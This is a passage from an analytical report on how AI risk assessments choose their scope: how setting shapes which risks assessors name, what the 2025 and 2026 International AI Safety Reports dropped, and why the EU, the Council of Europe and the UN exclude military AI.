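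The EU has its AI Act and the US relies mostly on companies to regulate themselves, but region alone made little difference to the number of risks mentioned. The two EU groups together mentioned 53 and the two US groups 48. Occupation alone also made little difference, with legal professionals mentioning 51 risks and citizens 50. Professionals named more risks than citizens in the EU and fewer in the US, but with groups this small, that pattern could easily be noise. Kieslich and colleagues treat the counts as trends.

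The most striking omission is the use of AI for case management, such as assigning new cases to lawyers in a firm. Twelve of the 50 legal professionals wrote about it, but none of the 50 citizens did, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. People who don't know how a law firm distributes its work are unlikely to name the risk that an AI will do it badly. The omission may not have mattered much here, because the scenarios seldom attached any risk to case management. Citizens also raised concerns that legal professionals had not identified or had given less priority, and Kieslich and colleagues give the vagueness of AI's output as an example.

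These findings are better evidence about assessors than about settings, because the researchers chose where the writers lived but didn't assign a place to the stories. One story was about motor accident cases in Illinois, another was about a tool that big Portuguese law firms had helped to develop, and an American legal professional wrote about a dispute under Bermuda law. The groups also differed in age, from an average of 30 for EU citizens to 40 for US legal professionals. A "legal professional" was anyone who told the recruitment platform that they worked in the legal sector or had a legal function, so the group could include clerks as well as judges.

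### The world or your own country

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* includes two of the Forum's surveys that come closer to varying the setting itself. One is about risks to the world. For the other, over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies identified the most severe threats to each country over the next two years.

In the world survey, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th out of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. For the country survey, the World Economic Forum lists only the top five risks in each economy, so AI has no single rank to compare with those two. The lists also don't distinguish a country whose business leaders ranked AI sixth from one whose leaders ranked it last.

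Even a full set of national rankings wouldn't isolate the effect of place. The country survey has its own list, with 34 risks instead of 33 and wording adapted to short-term, national effects. Its respondents are business leaders, who may worry about different things than other people in the same country. If AI ranked higher for the world than for individual countries, any of these could be the reason.

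The world survey contains a cleaner comparison, though it concerns the period. The same people assessed the same list of risks over two years and over ten, and AI ranked 25 places higher over the longer period, the largest rise of any risk. That is fairly good evidence that changing one part of a setting can change which risks seem important. It isn't evidence that the shorter period made respondents overlook anything, since they may have considered AI carefully and decided that it would become a serious danger only later.

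The form of the question also matters. The World Economic Forum asked respondents to pick the one risk most likely to cause a crisis "on a global scale" in 2026, and AI came 8th with 4% of the choices, compared with 30th place over two years. A risk can rank high in a count of first choices if a few people are very worried about it, even if most others consider it minor.

Both surveys give respondents a list of risks, so they can't show which risks people would fail to think of on their own. The list also separates AI from "State-based armed conflict" and "Geoeconomic confrontation". Someone who mainly fears that autonomous weapons will make war more likely has to choose which entry covers that fear, and the ranking for AI won't show which one they chose.

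### Changing only the setting

None of these comparisons changed only the setting. An experiment that did so would be fairly simple. Researchers could describe the medical translation model from the earlier example to a few hundred assessors, giving everyone the same form and time limit. Only one line would differ between versions, the one specifying whether the assessment was for one hospital, a national health service, or the world. Researchers would assign the versions at random so that the groups were otherwise alike.

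The assessors would describe the harms in their own words, because a checklist would remind them of harms they might otherwise miss. Other people would then sort the answers without knowing which version each assessor had received. They could count how many assessors in each group mentioned military use, dependence on a foreign supplier, or poor translations for patients whose languages have few speakers. They should also record any omissions the assessors acknowledged, since those aren't blind spots.

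Each assessor should see only one setting, because someone who had just listed the risks for the world would remember them when listing those for the hospital.

Comparing two countries takes more care, since Americans might name few risks for Malawi because they know little about it. To account for this, a study can recruit assessors in both countries and randomly give half of each group the American setting and half the Malawian one. If both groups missed the same risk whenever the setting was the United States, the setting would be the likely cause. If Americans missed it in both settings and Malawians in neither, the cause would more likely be the assessors' backgrounds.

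The groups would have to be larger than those in the legal study. If 20% of assessors mentioned dependence on a foreign supplier in one setting and 40% did in another, researchers would need about 80 people per setting to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 people per setting, they would have the same chance only if the second figure were nearly 60%.

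A difference between groups still wouldn't prove that the setting had led assessors to overlook a risk, because risks vary from place to place. A hospital where every patient speaks English has little reason to worry about translation into Chichewa. So the researchers would need an independent list of the harms that are plausible in each setting, perhaps drawn from local clinicians and records of past incidents. They could then count how many of those harms the assessors missed. Making that list would probably be the hardest part of the experiment, and the people making it could miss some harms too.

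Much of the other material needed to test this already exists. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used short stories that GPT-4 had written about ten harms from generative AI in the news media, such as fake news and unemployment. All the stories were set in the United States five years in the future, so the researchers recruited only people based there. Forty participants read the stories and proposed 12 remedies each, stating who should do what, and another 86 rated the proposals. Some of the forty gave responsibility to "Congress". They might have named foreign governments or international bodies if the stories had been set in Brazil, but with only one setting there is no way to tell.

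To test the effect of the setting, researchers could ask GPT-4 to move each story to another country and change as little else as possible. They could then replace the question about remedies with one about what else might go wrong, and for whom. Participants in the first survey took a median of 17 minutes and earned $4.50 each, so the cost would be low.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They had a language model rewrite nine of these American stories to show how the harm would change under different combinations of policies. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, rated each version for severity and for the number of people affected. The same system could presumably rewrite the stories for other countries.

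Some parts of the method would need changing first. The scale for the number of people affected runs from "A small number of people" to "The majority of people in society". In a story set in the United States, a harm to millions of people abroad has no obvious place on that scale. The researchers also checked o3-mini against 109 raters, all of whom lived in the US. Its severity ratings correlated well with theirs (0.79, where 1 is perfect), but that is no evidence that it would agree with raters in Nairobi.

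The human raters of an earlier, broader set of stories hardly agreed with each other. Their average reliability was 0.07, where 1 is complete agreement, and each story had only six or seven raters. An experiment that varied the setting would need many more raters per story, or differences between individuals could hide any effect of the setting.

Researchers could avoid that problem by using a language model as the assessor too. It could assess the same system for a hundred countries in an afternoon, with only the country's name changed. The results would show how that model responds to a setting, which is useful to know if organisations use it to draft their assessments, but they would be weaker evidence about people. Barnett and colleagues warn that language models are less suited to capturing how specific groups, especially marginalised ones, behave in particular contexts.

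## What do global assessments leave out?

The experiment just described would change only the setting. Two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* come close to the reverse. Both assess general-purpose AI in the same setting, the whole world, but the second covers far fewer risks.

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, started the *International AI Safety Report* series to give policymakers a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) drew on the work of 96 experts and gave 13 risks a chapter each. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out thirteen months later, in February 2026, and gave chapters to eight risks. The lengths below are approximate and come from the page numbers in each edition's contents list.

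| Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | 5 pages | 5 pages |
| Manipulation of opinion | 5 pages | 7 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | 7 pages |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 pages | 7 pages |
| Unreliable systems | 4 pages | 5 pages |
| Loss of control over AI | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Labour market | 9 pages | 5 pages |
| Human autonomy | no chapter | 7 pages |
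| Bias | 8 pages | no chapter |
| Global divide in AI research and development | 4 pages | no chapter |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 pages | no chapter |
| Environment | 11 pages | no chapter |
| Privacy | 5 pages | no chapter |
| Copyright | 5 pages | no chapter |
| All of these | 87 pages | 51 pages |

The six chapters that disappeared had filled 38 of the 87 pages, and the one on the environment had been the longest of all. (A further chapter, on models that anyone can download, moved to the part on managing risks.)

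According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, the report's scope is narrower than before, and the earlier edition also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote lists these four omissions, so they aren't blind spots. The research divide and market concentration are harder to classify because the footnote doesn't name them, though "such as" indicates that the list is incomplete.

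A subject can still appear in a report after its chapter is dropped. The 2026 edition lists the uneven spread of AI among its key developments, with over half the population using it in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This concerns who uses AI, whereas the dropped chapter covered who has the means to develop it. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw includes "concentration of power" among the challenges the new edition reviews, but none of its eight risk chapters covers it. Someone who read only the foreword and the footnote could think the chapter on market concentration was still in the report.

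After what they call extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They expect rigorous analysis to be especially useful there because uncertainty is high. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments emphasised frontier risks such as misuse and loss of control while recognising wider concerns about human rights, fairness and privacy. Finally, they wanted to complement other assessments of these wider concerns, and they name the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as an example.

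The frontier test doesn't separate the old chapters very clearly. Copyright disputes arise with modest models as well as the most advanced ones, so that chapter was a natural one to cut. Market concentration looks more like a frontier risk, since the high cost of training the most capable models is one reason so few companies make them. The labour market chapter remained, although fairly ordinary AI can also replace a worker.

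The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the people involved also changed. Only 13 of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group are among the 33 writers of the 2026 edition. Governments nominated members of an advisory panel for both editions, and the published list for 2026 no longer includes the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, so this probably had little to do with the narrower scope, and a change of place can't have caused it.

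### Three global reports from 2026

Whether the cuts matter depends partly on what other global reports cover. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025 to advise member states. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July.

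Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It came out in November and is meant for governments, international organisations, companies and researchers. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference's staff. The wider list of contributors includes Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, and foreign bodies such as the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa.

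The three reports divide up the subject differently. The table shows where each one puts the main risks.

| Risk | Bengio and colleagues, February | United Nations, July | Qiao and colleagues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and cyberattacks | Malicious use | Security, systems and environment | Misuse and criminal risks |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Malicious use | Security; also an evidence gap | Misuse; catastrophic risks |
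| Manipulation and false content | Malicious use | Human rights, information and democracy | Information integrity risks |
| Unreliable systems | Malfunctions | Management, governance and reliability | Critical system risks |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Security, systems and environment | Catastrophic and existential risks |
| Jobs | Systemic risks | Economic implications | Social cognition and structural risks |
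| Human autonomy | Systemic risks | Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Social cognition and structural risks |
| Bias | No chapter | Human rights, information and democracy | No category |
| Privacy | No chapter | Human rights, information and democracy | Brief mention under misuse |
| Environment | No chapter | Security, systems and environment | No category |
| Market concentration | No chapter | A heading of its own | Brief mention under critical systems |
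| Research divide | No chapter | A heading of its own | No category |
| Copyright | No chapter | Two passing mentions | No category |

The UN panel covered five of the six subjects that the Safety Report had dropped, but at very different lengths. Market concentration and the divide between countries each get a substantial discussion. The environment gets a few sentences on energy, water, emissions and electronic waste, and an entry in the list of evidence gaps for the lack of standard measurements across AI's whole life cycle. Copyright comes up once as a legal question that countries need to settle to attract investors, and once among several bodies of law that may have to adapt. Neither passage is about harm to writers or artists.

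Qiao and colleagues sort risks by their impact, using tests of AI models, records of incidents and expert judgement. Their incident data come from an OECD monitor that collects media reports, and its count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025. Using incident records could help explain why the environment has no category, since a data centre's growing use of water may never produce an incident with a date and a victim, as a deepfake fraud does. This can't be the whole explanation, because their report includes slow changes in employment and education.

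Both the UN panel and the World Internet Conference also leave out military AI, and both state this openly.

The reports aren't independent. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report on several points, and so do Qiao and colleagues. Besides Bengio's two roles, Zeng was China's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2025, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition. These connections make it easier to divide up the work, but they also mean that when all three reports treat a subject as minor, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

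### How 272 experts rank the risks

A survey of experts can help check whether the missing subjects are the less serious ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

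The study used the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new safeguards, and once assuming that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts.

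| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

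The order of these five means little because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical safeguards, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The ranking gives some support to the Safety Report's narrower scope, because discrimination and loss of privacy didn't make the top five, but less support for dropping environmental risks or market concentration. "Centralisation of power" is a broader category than market concentration, but it includes the advantages of those who own powerful AI systems. The result for the environment is less reliable, because only 34 of the experts claimed any expertise in it, the fewest for any risk, and people who specialise in a danger may be especially worried about it.

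Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone, whatever their field, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. Over-reliance on AI ranked 8th by this measure but 20th by severity, so the ranking depends on how the question is asked, as it did in the World Economic Forum's surveys.

The experts judged the information, finance and national security sectors the most vulnerable across the risks. Health care scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and over-reliance. Among seven kinds of actor, they judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers and employees whom AI affects) highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and companies that provide computing power and data the least vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of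 general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The study's stakeholder groups are very broad. "Affected stakeholders" could include both a nurse in Lilongwe and a software engineer in Seattle. The study has no results by country or income, so it can't show harms that fall mainly on one region. It adapted its sectors from a North American classification and grouped agriculture with mining, construction and manufacturing. That combined sector scored fairly low, which Saeri and colleagues link to its limited use of AI. It might score differently in a country where most people farm.

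Of the 211 experts on the panel whose region the study reports, 167 were in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and some participants nominated themselves through a public form. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

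Saeri and colleagues also discuss the limits of the category list. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons to one person misusing a commercial AI tool. Combining several dangers in one category makes a catastrophe from that category more likely, so its high rank may come partly from how broadly it was defined. The severity scale was also a problem because it had to treat different kinds of harm as equivalent. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover of the world might belong at the same severity level as 100 million deaths instead of one million. They add that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so.

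### What existing frameworks cover

The MIT AI Risk Repository, the source of those 24 categories, also shows how often lists of risks include each category. *Repository Update* (2025) introduced the fourth version, which added nine frameworks and about 200 entries. The repository now holds over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, up from about 770 risks from 43 frameworks in August 2024.

The published figures on coverage date from that first version, which had 23 categories. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), the average framework mentioned only 34% of them. Nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned less than 20%, and the most comprehensive one mentioned 70%. Discrimination appeared in 63% of frameworks, privacy in 61% and lack of robustness in 59%. Competitive races and damage to the shared information that a society relies on each appeared in 12%, and the welfare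 of AI systems appeared in 2%.

Twelve percent of 43 frameworks is about five documents, and the 31 frameworks added since then could have changed the figures a good deal. A low share isn't necessarily a failing, since a framework about chatbots has no reason to cover arms races. Still, it's striking that so few of the lists included competitive races, which tied for the highest severity in the Delphi study. Discrimination and privacy, which the Safety Report dropped, were the two most common entries, so Bengio and colleagues had some reason to expect that others would cover them.

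Environmental harm and the centralisation of power get relatively little coverage in AI law and policy. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 documents in CSET's collection. The risks that came up most were governance failure, security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists environmental harm and centralisation of power among the five risks that the fewest documents covered.

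That finding deserves some caution because the researchers compared five models with human reviewers on only six documents before choosing Claude. If Claude missed risks related to power as often as GPT-4o did in the news study, the documents would seem to neglect these risks more than they do. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) has since extended the project to over 1,000 documents.

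### Is it safe to narrow a global report?

Under the threshold model, a panel that covers fewer subjects can use a lower threshold because it can study each one more closely. This matters most where the evidence is thin and contested, as it is for loss of control.

The page counts don't show greater depth. The seven risks with chapters in both editions had about 49 pages in 2025 and 44 in 2026. The report also got shorter overall, with the conclusion starting on page 146 instead of page 214. This is only weak evidence against greater depth, because page layouts differ and a shorter chapter can contain better analysis. A shorter report may also be more useful to a minister with little time.

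Dividing the work between reports makes sense if another body covers the remaining subjects soon enough. In this case the handover went fairly well. The Safety Report named the UN panel, which within five months had written about nearly everything on the list, including the two subjects missing from the footnote. It helped that one person had a leading role in both the report and the panel.

But the UN panel had published nothing when the Safety Report dropped its chapters, and the report it has published since is preliminary. That report covers AI's opportunities and risks in about 46 pages, while the six dropped chapters alone had 38. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel also plans a separate brief on AI and the environment but has given no date. Until these appear, a government that wants a detailed global review of AI's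 environmental effects from either series has to use the Safety Report's 2025 edition. Its writers finished work in December 2024, and AI companies have built many data centres since then.

The two bodies that divide up the subjects also work under different constraints. The Safety Report's writers have full discretion over its content, while the UN panel aims for broad consensus among its 40 members and can't go beyond the mandate the General Assembly gave it. If the Safety Report leaves a subject to the UN panel, but the panel's members disagree sharply about it or the mandate excludes it, neither report may cover it.

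Copyright is the clearest example of a subject that none of the three reports covered. Courts and legislatures in many countries are working on it, but each country is doing so separately, and a novelist whose books were used to train a model abroad may have no claim that a court at home can hear.

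## Why do so many assessments leave out military use?

A law or mandate often excludes military AI before the assessors start work, whereas nothing prevented the global reports from covering copyright. Assessors studying a hospital or a welfare office also have little reason to consider armies, but narrow settings can't be the whole explanation, because the main global assessments leave out military use too.

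### Two European exclusions

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, and to organisations abroad whose systems produce output for use there. Paragraph 3 excludes systems in so far as anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, sells or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that nobody has put on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

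The duty to write a fundamental rights impact assessment comes from the same Act and has the same exemption for military use, so an army that uses AI to select targets doesn't have to write one.

However, systems can move between military and civilian use. Recital 24 in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble covers several such cases.

| History of the system | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company develops it for an army, and only the army uses it | No |
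| A company develops it for an army, and a rescue service or police force later uses it | Yes, and the new user must make sure that it complies |
| A company sells it for both military and civilian purposes | Yes, but the army's own use stays outside |
| A company sells it for civilian purposes, and an army adopts it | Not to the army's use |

A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public therefore keeps its obligations when an army becomes a customer, but those obligations don't cover how the army uses the model.

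The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, has its own treaty on AI. In its explanatory report, it expects each country to begin by assessing the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. National defence matters "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", as the cybersecurity news site SecurityWeek quotes the text. The exception for national security is looser, because a country "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its security interests but may choose to.

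The drafters took the AI treaty's wording on defence from the Council of Europe's founding Statute of 1949, which excludes national defence from all the organisation's work. The European Commission (2025) gives the same origin in a proposal for an EU decision on the AI treaty. The clause can hardly express a judgement about AI, since the rule behind it is older than the field. It stayed in the treaty even though eleven states from outside the organisation, including Japan, Peru and the United States, took part in the negotiations as observers.

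US and Canadian rules on how government departments use AI have also exempted national security systems.

### The same gap at the global level

The UN's scientific panel on AI has the whole world as its setting, but the resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), excludes military use in its preamble. The panel's activities are "limited to the non-military domain" and "do not refer to artificial intelligence ...".

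The numbered paragraphs contain the panel's instructions to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they don't repeat the limit. A preamble normally guides how a resolution is read and doesn't impose duties by itself, so the panel could have tried a loose interpretation, but it chose a strict one. Its July 2026 United Nations report describes the sentence as an explicit limit and leaves out military applications and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision.

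The limit became explicit only gradually. The United Nations' *Elements Paper* (2025), which compiled governments' views in February of that year, proposed a panel to assess AI's capabilities, impacts and risks and give early warnings, with no exception for military AI. By June, the second revision of the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), included the phrase "non-military domain", but only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for the panel.

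In the third revision, the United Nations applied the limit to the resolution itself, stating that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The policy observatory Digital Watch, in *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, dates this version to 24 June and lists the clarification among its additions. The fourth revision, of 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the panel and of the Global Dialogue, the annual meeting at which the panel presents its report. The General Assembly adopted almost the same words on 26 August.

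The setting was the whole world in every draft, and only the exclusion clause changed. Comparing the drafts therefore comes closer than most of the evidence to separating the effect of the clause from that of the setting. But the change may be smaller than it looks, because the Compact already concerned only non-military matters and governments may have taken the limit for granted in February. The drafts also don't show who asked for the clause or why.

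Qiao and colleagues, in their report for the World Internet Conference, describe military applications as "an important part of AI safety governance" but leave them out, in keeping with what they call the report's research focus. They don't cite a rule that requires the exclusion, or explain why a focus on the most capable AI should exclude military applications.

The Safety Report's 2025 edition is harder to classify. It covers general-purpose AI and excludes "narrow AI", meaning systems built for a specific task. It mentions lethal autonomous weapons as a military application of narrow AI and adds that "such topics are covered in other fora". This explains why autonomous weapons are missing. It is less clear why there is no chapter on military use of general-purpose models, since those aren't narrow AI. If "such topics" means all military applications, the report recorded the omission.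 If it means only applications of narrow AI, military use of general-purpose models is a blind spot, because the report neither covers it nor lists it as an exclusion.

### Geography or mandate?

A law for 27 countries, a treaty open to countries beyond Europe, and three global assessments all exclude military use, so widening the setting evidently doesn't remove the exclusion. In the EU and the Council of Europe, the limit comes from founding treaties. At the UN, it comes from the governments that wrote the panel's mandate. In the other two global reports, the exclusion seems to have been the assessors' choice, so "mandate" explains every case only if it includes limits that assessors set for themselves.

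When no clause excludes weapons, people who assess global risks can give them a high priority, as the experts in the Delphi study did. But "weapons and cyberattacks" was already on their list, so the result doesn't show that a global setting alone would have led them to consider weapons.

Narrow settings hide some military use from assessors. The hospital in the earlier example could assess its translation model thoroughly without learning that an army uses the same model to translate intercepted messages. No clause stops the hospital from considering this, but its team is unlikely to think of the army when listing patients, staff and suppliers, or to record the omission. The cause here is the hospital's sector rather than its location, since the team would miss the army's use even if it took place nearby.

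If the EU repealed its military exclusion and required armies to assess their targeting systems, most of the people endangered by those systems would still live outside the EU. Article 2 extends the AI Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union", and an assessor who considered only people in the EU could write a full report on a weapon and find few victims. The exclusion and the choice of setting can hide the same harm, so removing only one of them may not reveal it.

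### Why some biological and chemical risks disappear too

The UN panel's exclusion covers more than drones and missiles. People might also use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, and the panel places these dangers outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain", as when the developers work for an army.

It still includes misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminal gangs, and lists it among the gaps in the evidence. According to the United Nations, studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents. The size of the risk, and the conditions under which someone could deliberately start a pandemic, remain poorly understood.

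So the panel can examine a cult that uses a model to make a pathogen, but not an army that does the same. A developer who tests the model for dangerous knowledge can't tell these cases apart, because the model's answers are the same in both. Some cases fall in between, such as a state laboratory that supplies a militia, or military scientists who produce a dangerous virus to test a vaccine. The words "to the extent" leave the panel to decide how much of each case it can discuss.

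The division may also affect which evidence the panel looks for. A central worry about non-state actors is that a model could make up for their lack of training, so the natural experiment is to give novices a model and see how far they get. A state weapons programme already employs trained scientists. It would gain more from a model that helps experts do something new, and an experiment with novices does little to measure that. A panel confined to non-state actors has less reason to collect evidence on experts, even though a virus that escaped from a military laboratory would also infect civilians.

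### Reasons to leave the subject out

The EU's lawmakers had a legal reason to exclude military use, because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the AI Act also cites the special character of defence policy, and describes public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This is a good argument about who may make binding rules, but a weaker one against studying military AI. The resolution that created the UN panel makes its reports "non-prescriptive", so a chapter on military AI wouldn't take any power away from a defence ministry.

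Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Armies don't publish the error rates of their targeting systems, and outside assessors who guessed at them could mislead their readers. But in 2025 the Safety Report gave a chapter to biological and chemical attacks, even though it noted that much of the research on them is classified, which makes a comprehensive assessment difficult. Assessors can likewise describe what is public about military systems and say how much is missing. They do have to take care not to publish details of a weapon's weaknesses that could help someone exploit them.

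The best defence of the UN's clause is probably political. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, and the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments with large military programmes might have resisted letting such a panel examine them. If the alternative was no panel at all, the exclusion was worth accepting, because the panel has since given governments a shared account of many civilian risks. The limit became broader in the drafts as the negotiations neared their end, which is consistent with such a bargain but doesn't prove that anyone made one.

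The UN also deals with military AI separately. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), a General Assembly resolution, affirmed that international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The resolution came through the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and since 2023 they have held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

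A separate forum can bring in people who understand weapons and the laws of war, whom a panel of AI researchers might lack. But a forum can negotiate about a risk without assessing it, so separating military from civilian AI works only if somebody on the military side also collects the evidence and publishes it regularly, as the UN panel does for civilian AI.

### When armies use civilian models

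Assessing military and civilian AI in separate forums makes the most sense when the technologies differ. A guided missile and a hospital chatbot have little in common, so two groups can study them separately without missing much. General-purpose models are harder to split this way because an army and a hospital can use the same one.

A civilian assessment of such a model may cover nearly all of its use but only a small part of the harm. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 uses are civilian, with an expected harm of 1 unit each, and the remaining one is military, with an expected harm of 5,000 units. A civilian assessment would cover 99.9% of the uses but only 999 of the 5,999 units of harm, or about 17%. If the military use had an expected harm of only 5 units, the assessment would cover 99.5% of the harm, and leaving out military use would hardly matter. These numbers are invented, and nobody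 outside the armed forces is in a good position to supply real ones.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that assessors miss military use even when they think about national security. They believe that policymakers have concentrated on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and that this focus has obscured how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

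On this account, the omission comes from a risk taxonomy. If "CBRN" is the only heading for military danger, an assessor could fill it in carefully and never consider surveillance. This can happen without a clause excluding military use, and a global setting wouldn't prevent it.

Khlaaf and colleagues are especially worried about personal data. Companies train commercial models on information about ordinary people, scraped from the internet or bought from data brokers. An army could use the same information to identify and track people. It could also adapt a commercial model with its own data, while an adversary could query the public version. Keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret doesn't fully protect this data, because attackers can extract some of the training data from the model's answers. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's data can backfire,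 since comparing the model before and after may allow an attacker to reconstruct what the developer removed.

Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that policymakers should consider keeping personal data out of commercial models' training data, and that military systems may need to be separate from those models. They also criticise rules based on the amount of computing used in training. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Almost no model had passed those thresholds when they wrote, so an army could use existing models without triggering a report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

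### How strong is the argument?

The obvious reason to focus on CBRN risks is their severity. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a series of mistaken air strikes, so even a small chance of one may deserve a lot of attention. Khlaaf and colleagues call these risks hypothetical, which was easier to say in 2024, before the UN panel found that less expertise was needed to cause such harm. But their complaint about leaving out military use doesn't depend on CBRN risks being hypothetical, because an assessment can cover surveillance as well as pandemics, however severe a pandemic would be.

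There is also too little evidence about commercial models to support the argument. The deadliest examples in *Mind the Gap* are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues link them to a significant civilian death toll, but acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. The use of these systems shows that error-prone predictions from personal data can contribute to deaths, but not that a commercial chatbot has done so.

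For commercial models, the examples are mostly proposals and sales material. Microsoft suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help the Pentagon's computers recognise battlefield conditions. The contractor Primer Technologies advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources, which can be deliberately deceptive. Khlaaf and colleagues also cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often escalated a conflict. These examples are good evidence that companies wanted to sell such tools in 2024 and that the tools could be dangerous, but weaker evidence of how often armies relied on them.

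It is also uncertain how much the personal data in a commercial model would add to an army's own sources. An intelligence service that can intercept phone calls might learn little from traces of old web pages, and Khlaaf and colleagues don't measure how much more it would learn. The concern seems more serious with groups that lack such resources. One example from Khlaaf and colleagues combines a commercial face-search service with a foundation model to infer a stranger's name and job.

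They partly acknowledge the limits of their remedy. A model built only for the military would still make mistakes, and attackers could still extract data from it. Keeping military models separate would mainly help an army trace who had supplied and labelled the data, and so detect tampering. They say the US Navy's chief information officer had similar doubts about commercial models and did not recommend them for "operational use cases".

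These replies reduce confidence that surveillance with commercial models is already a major cause of harm. They don't justify an assessment that describes a general-purpose model as a civilian product when armies use it too. To justify that description, assessors would need to know that the military use is rare or fairly harmless, and excluding military use gives them no reason to find out.

### Uses that are neither clearly military nor clearly civilian

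The clauses also differ in what they exclude. The table applies their wording to four cases.

| Use of AI | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty | UN General Assembly mandate for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army selects targets | Out | Out | Out |
| An intelligence agency searches phone records for spies | Out | Each country may leave it out | In, if the agency is civilian |
| Police search for a burglar | In | In | In |
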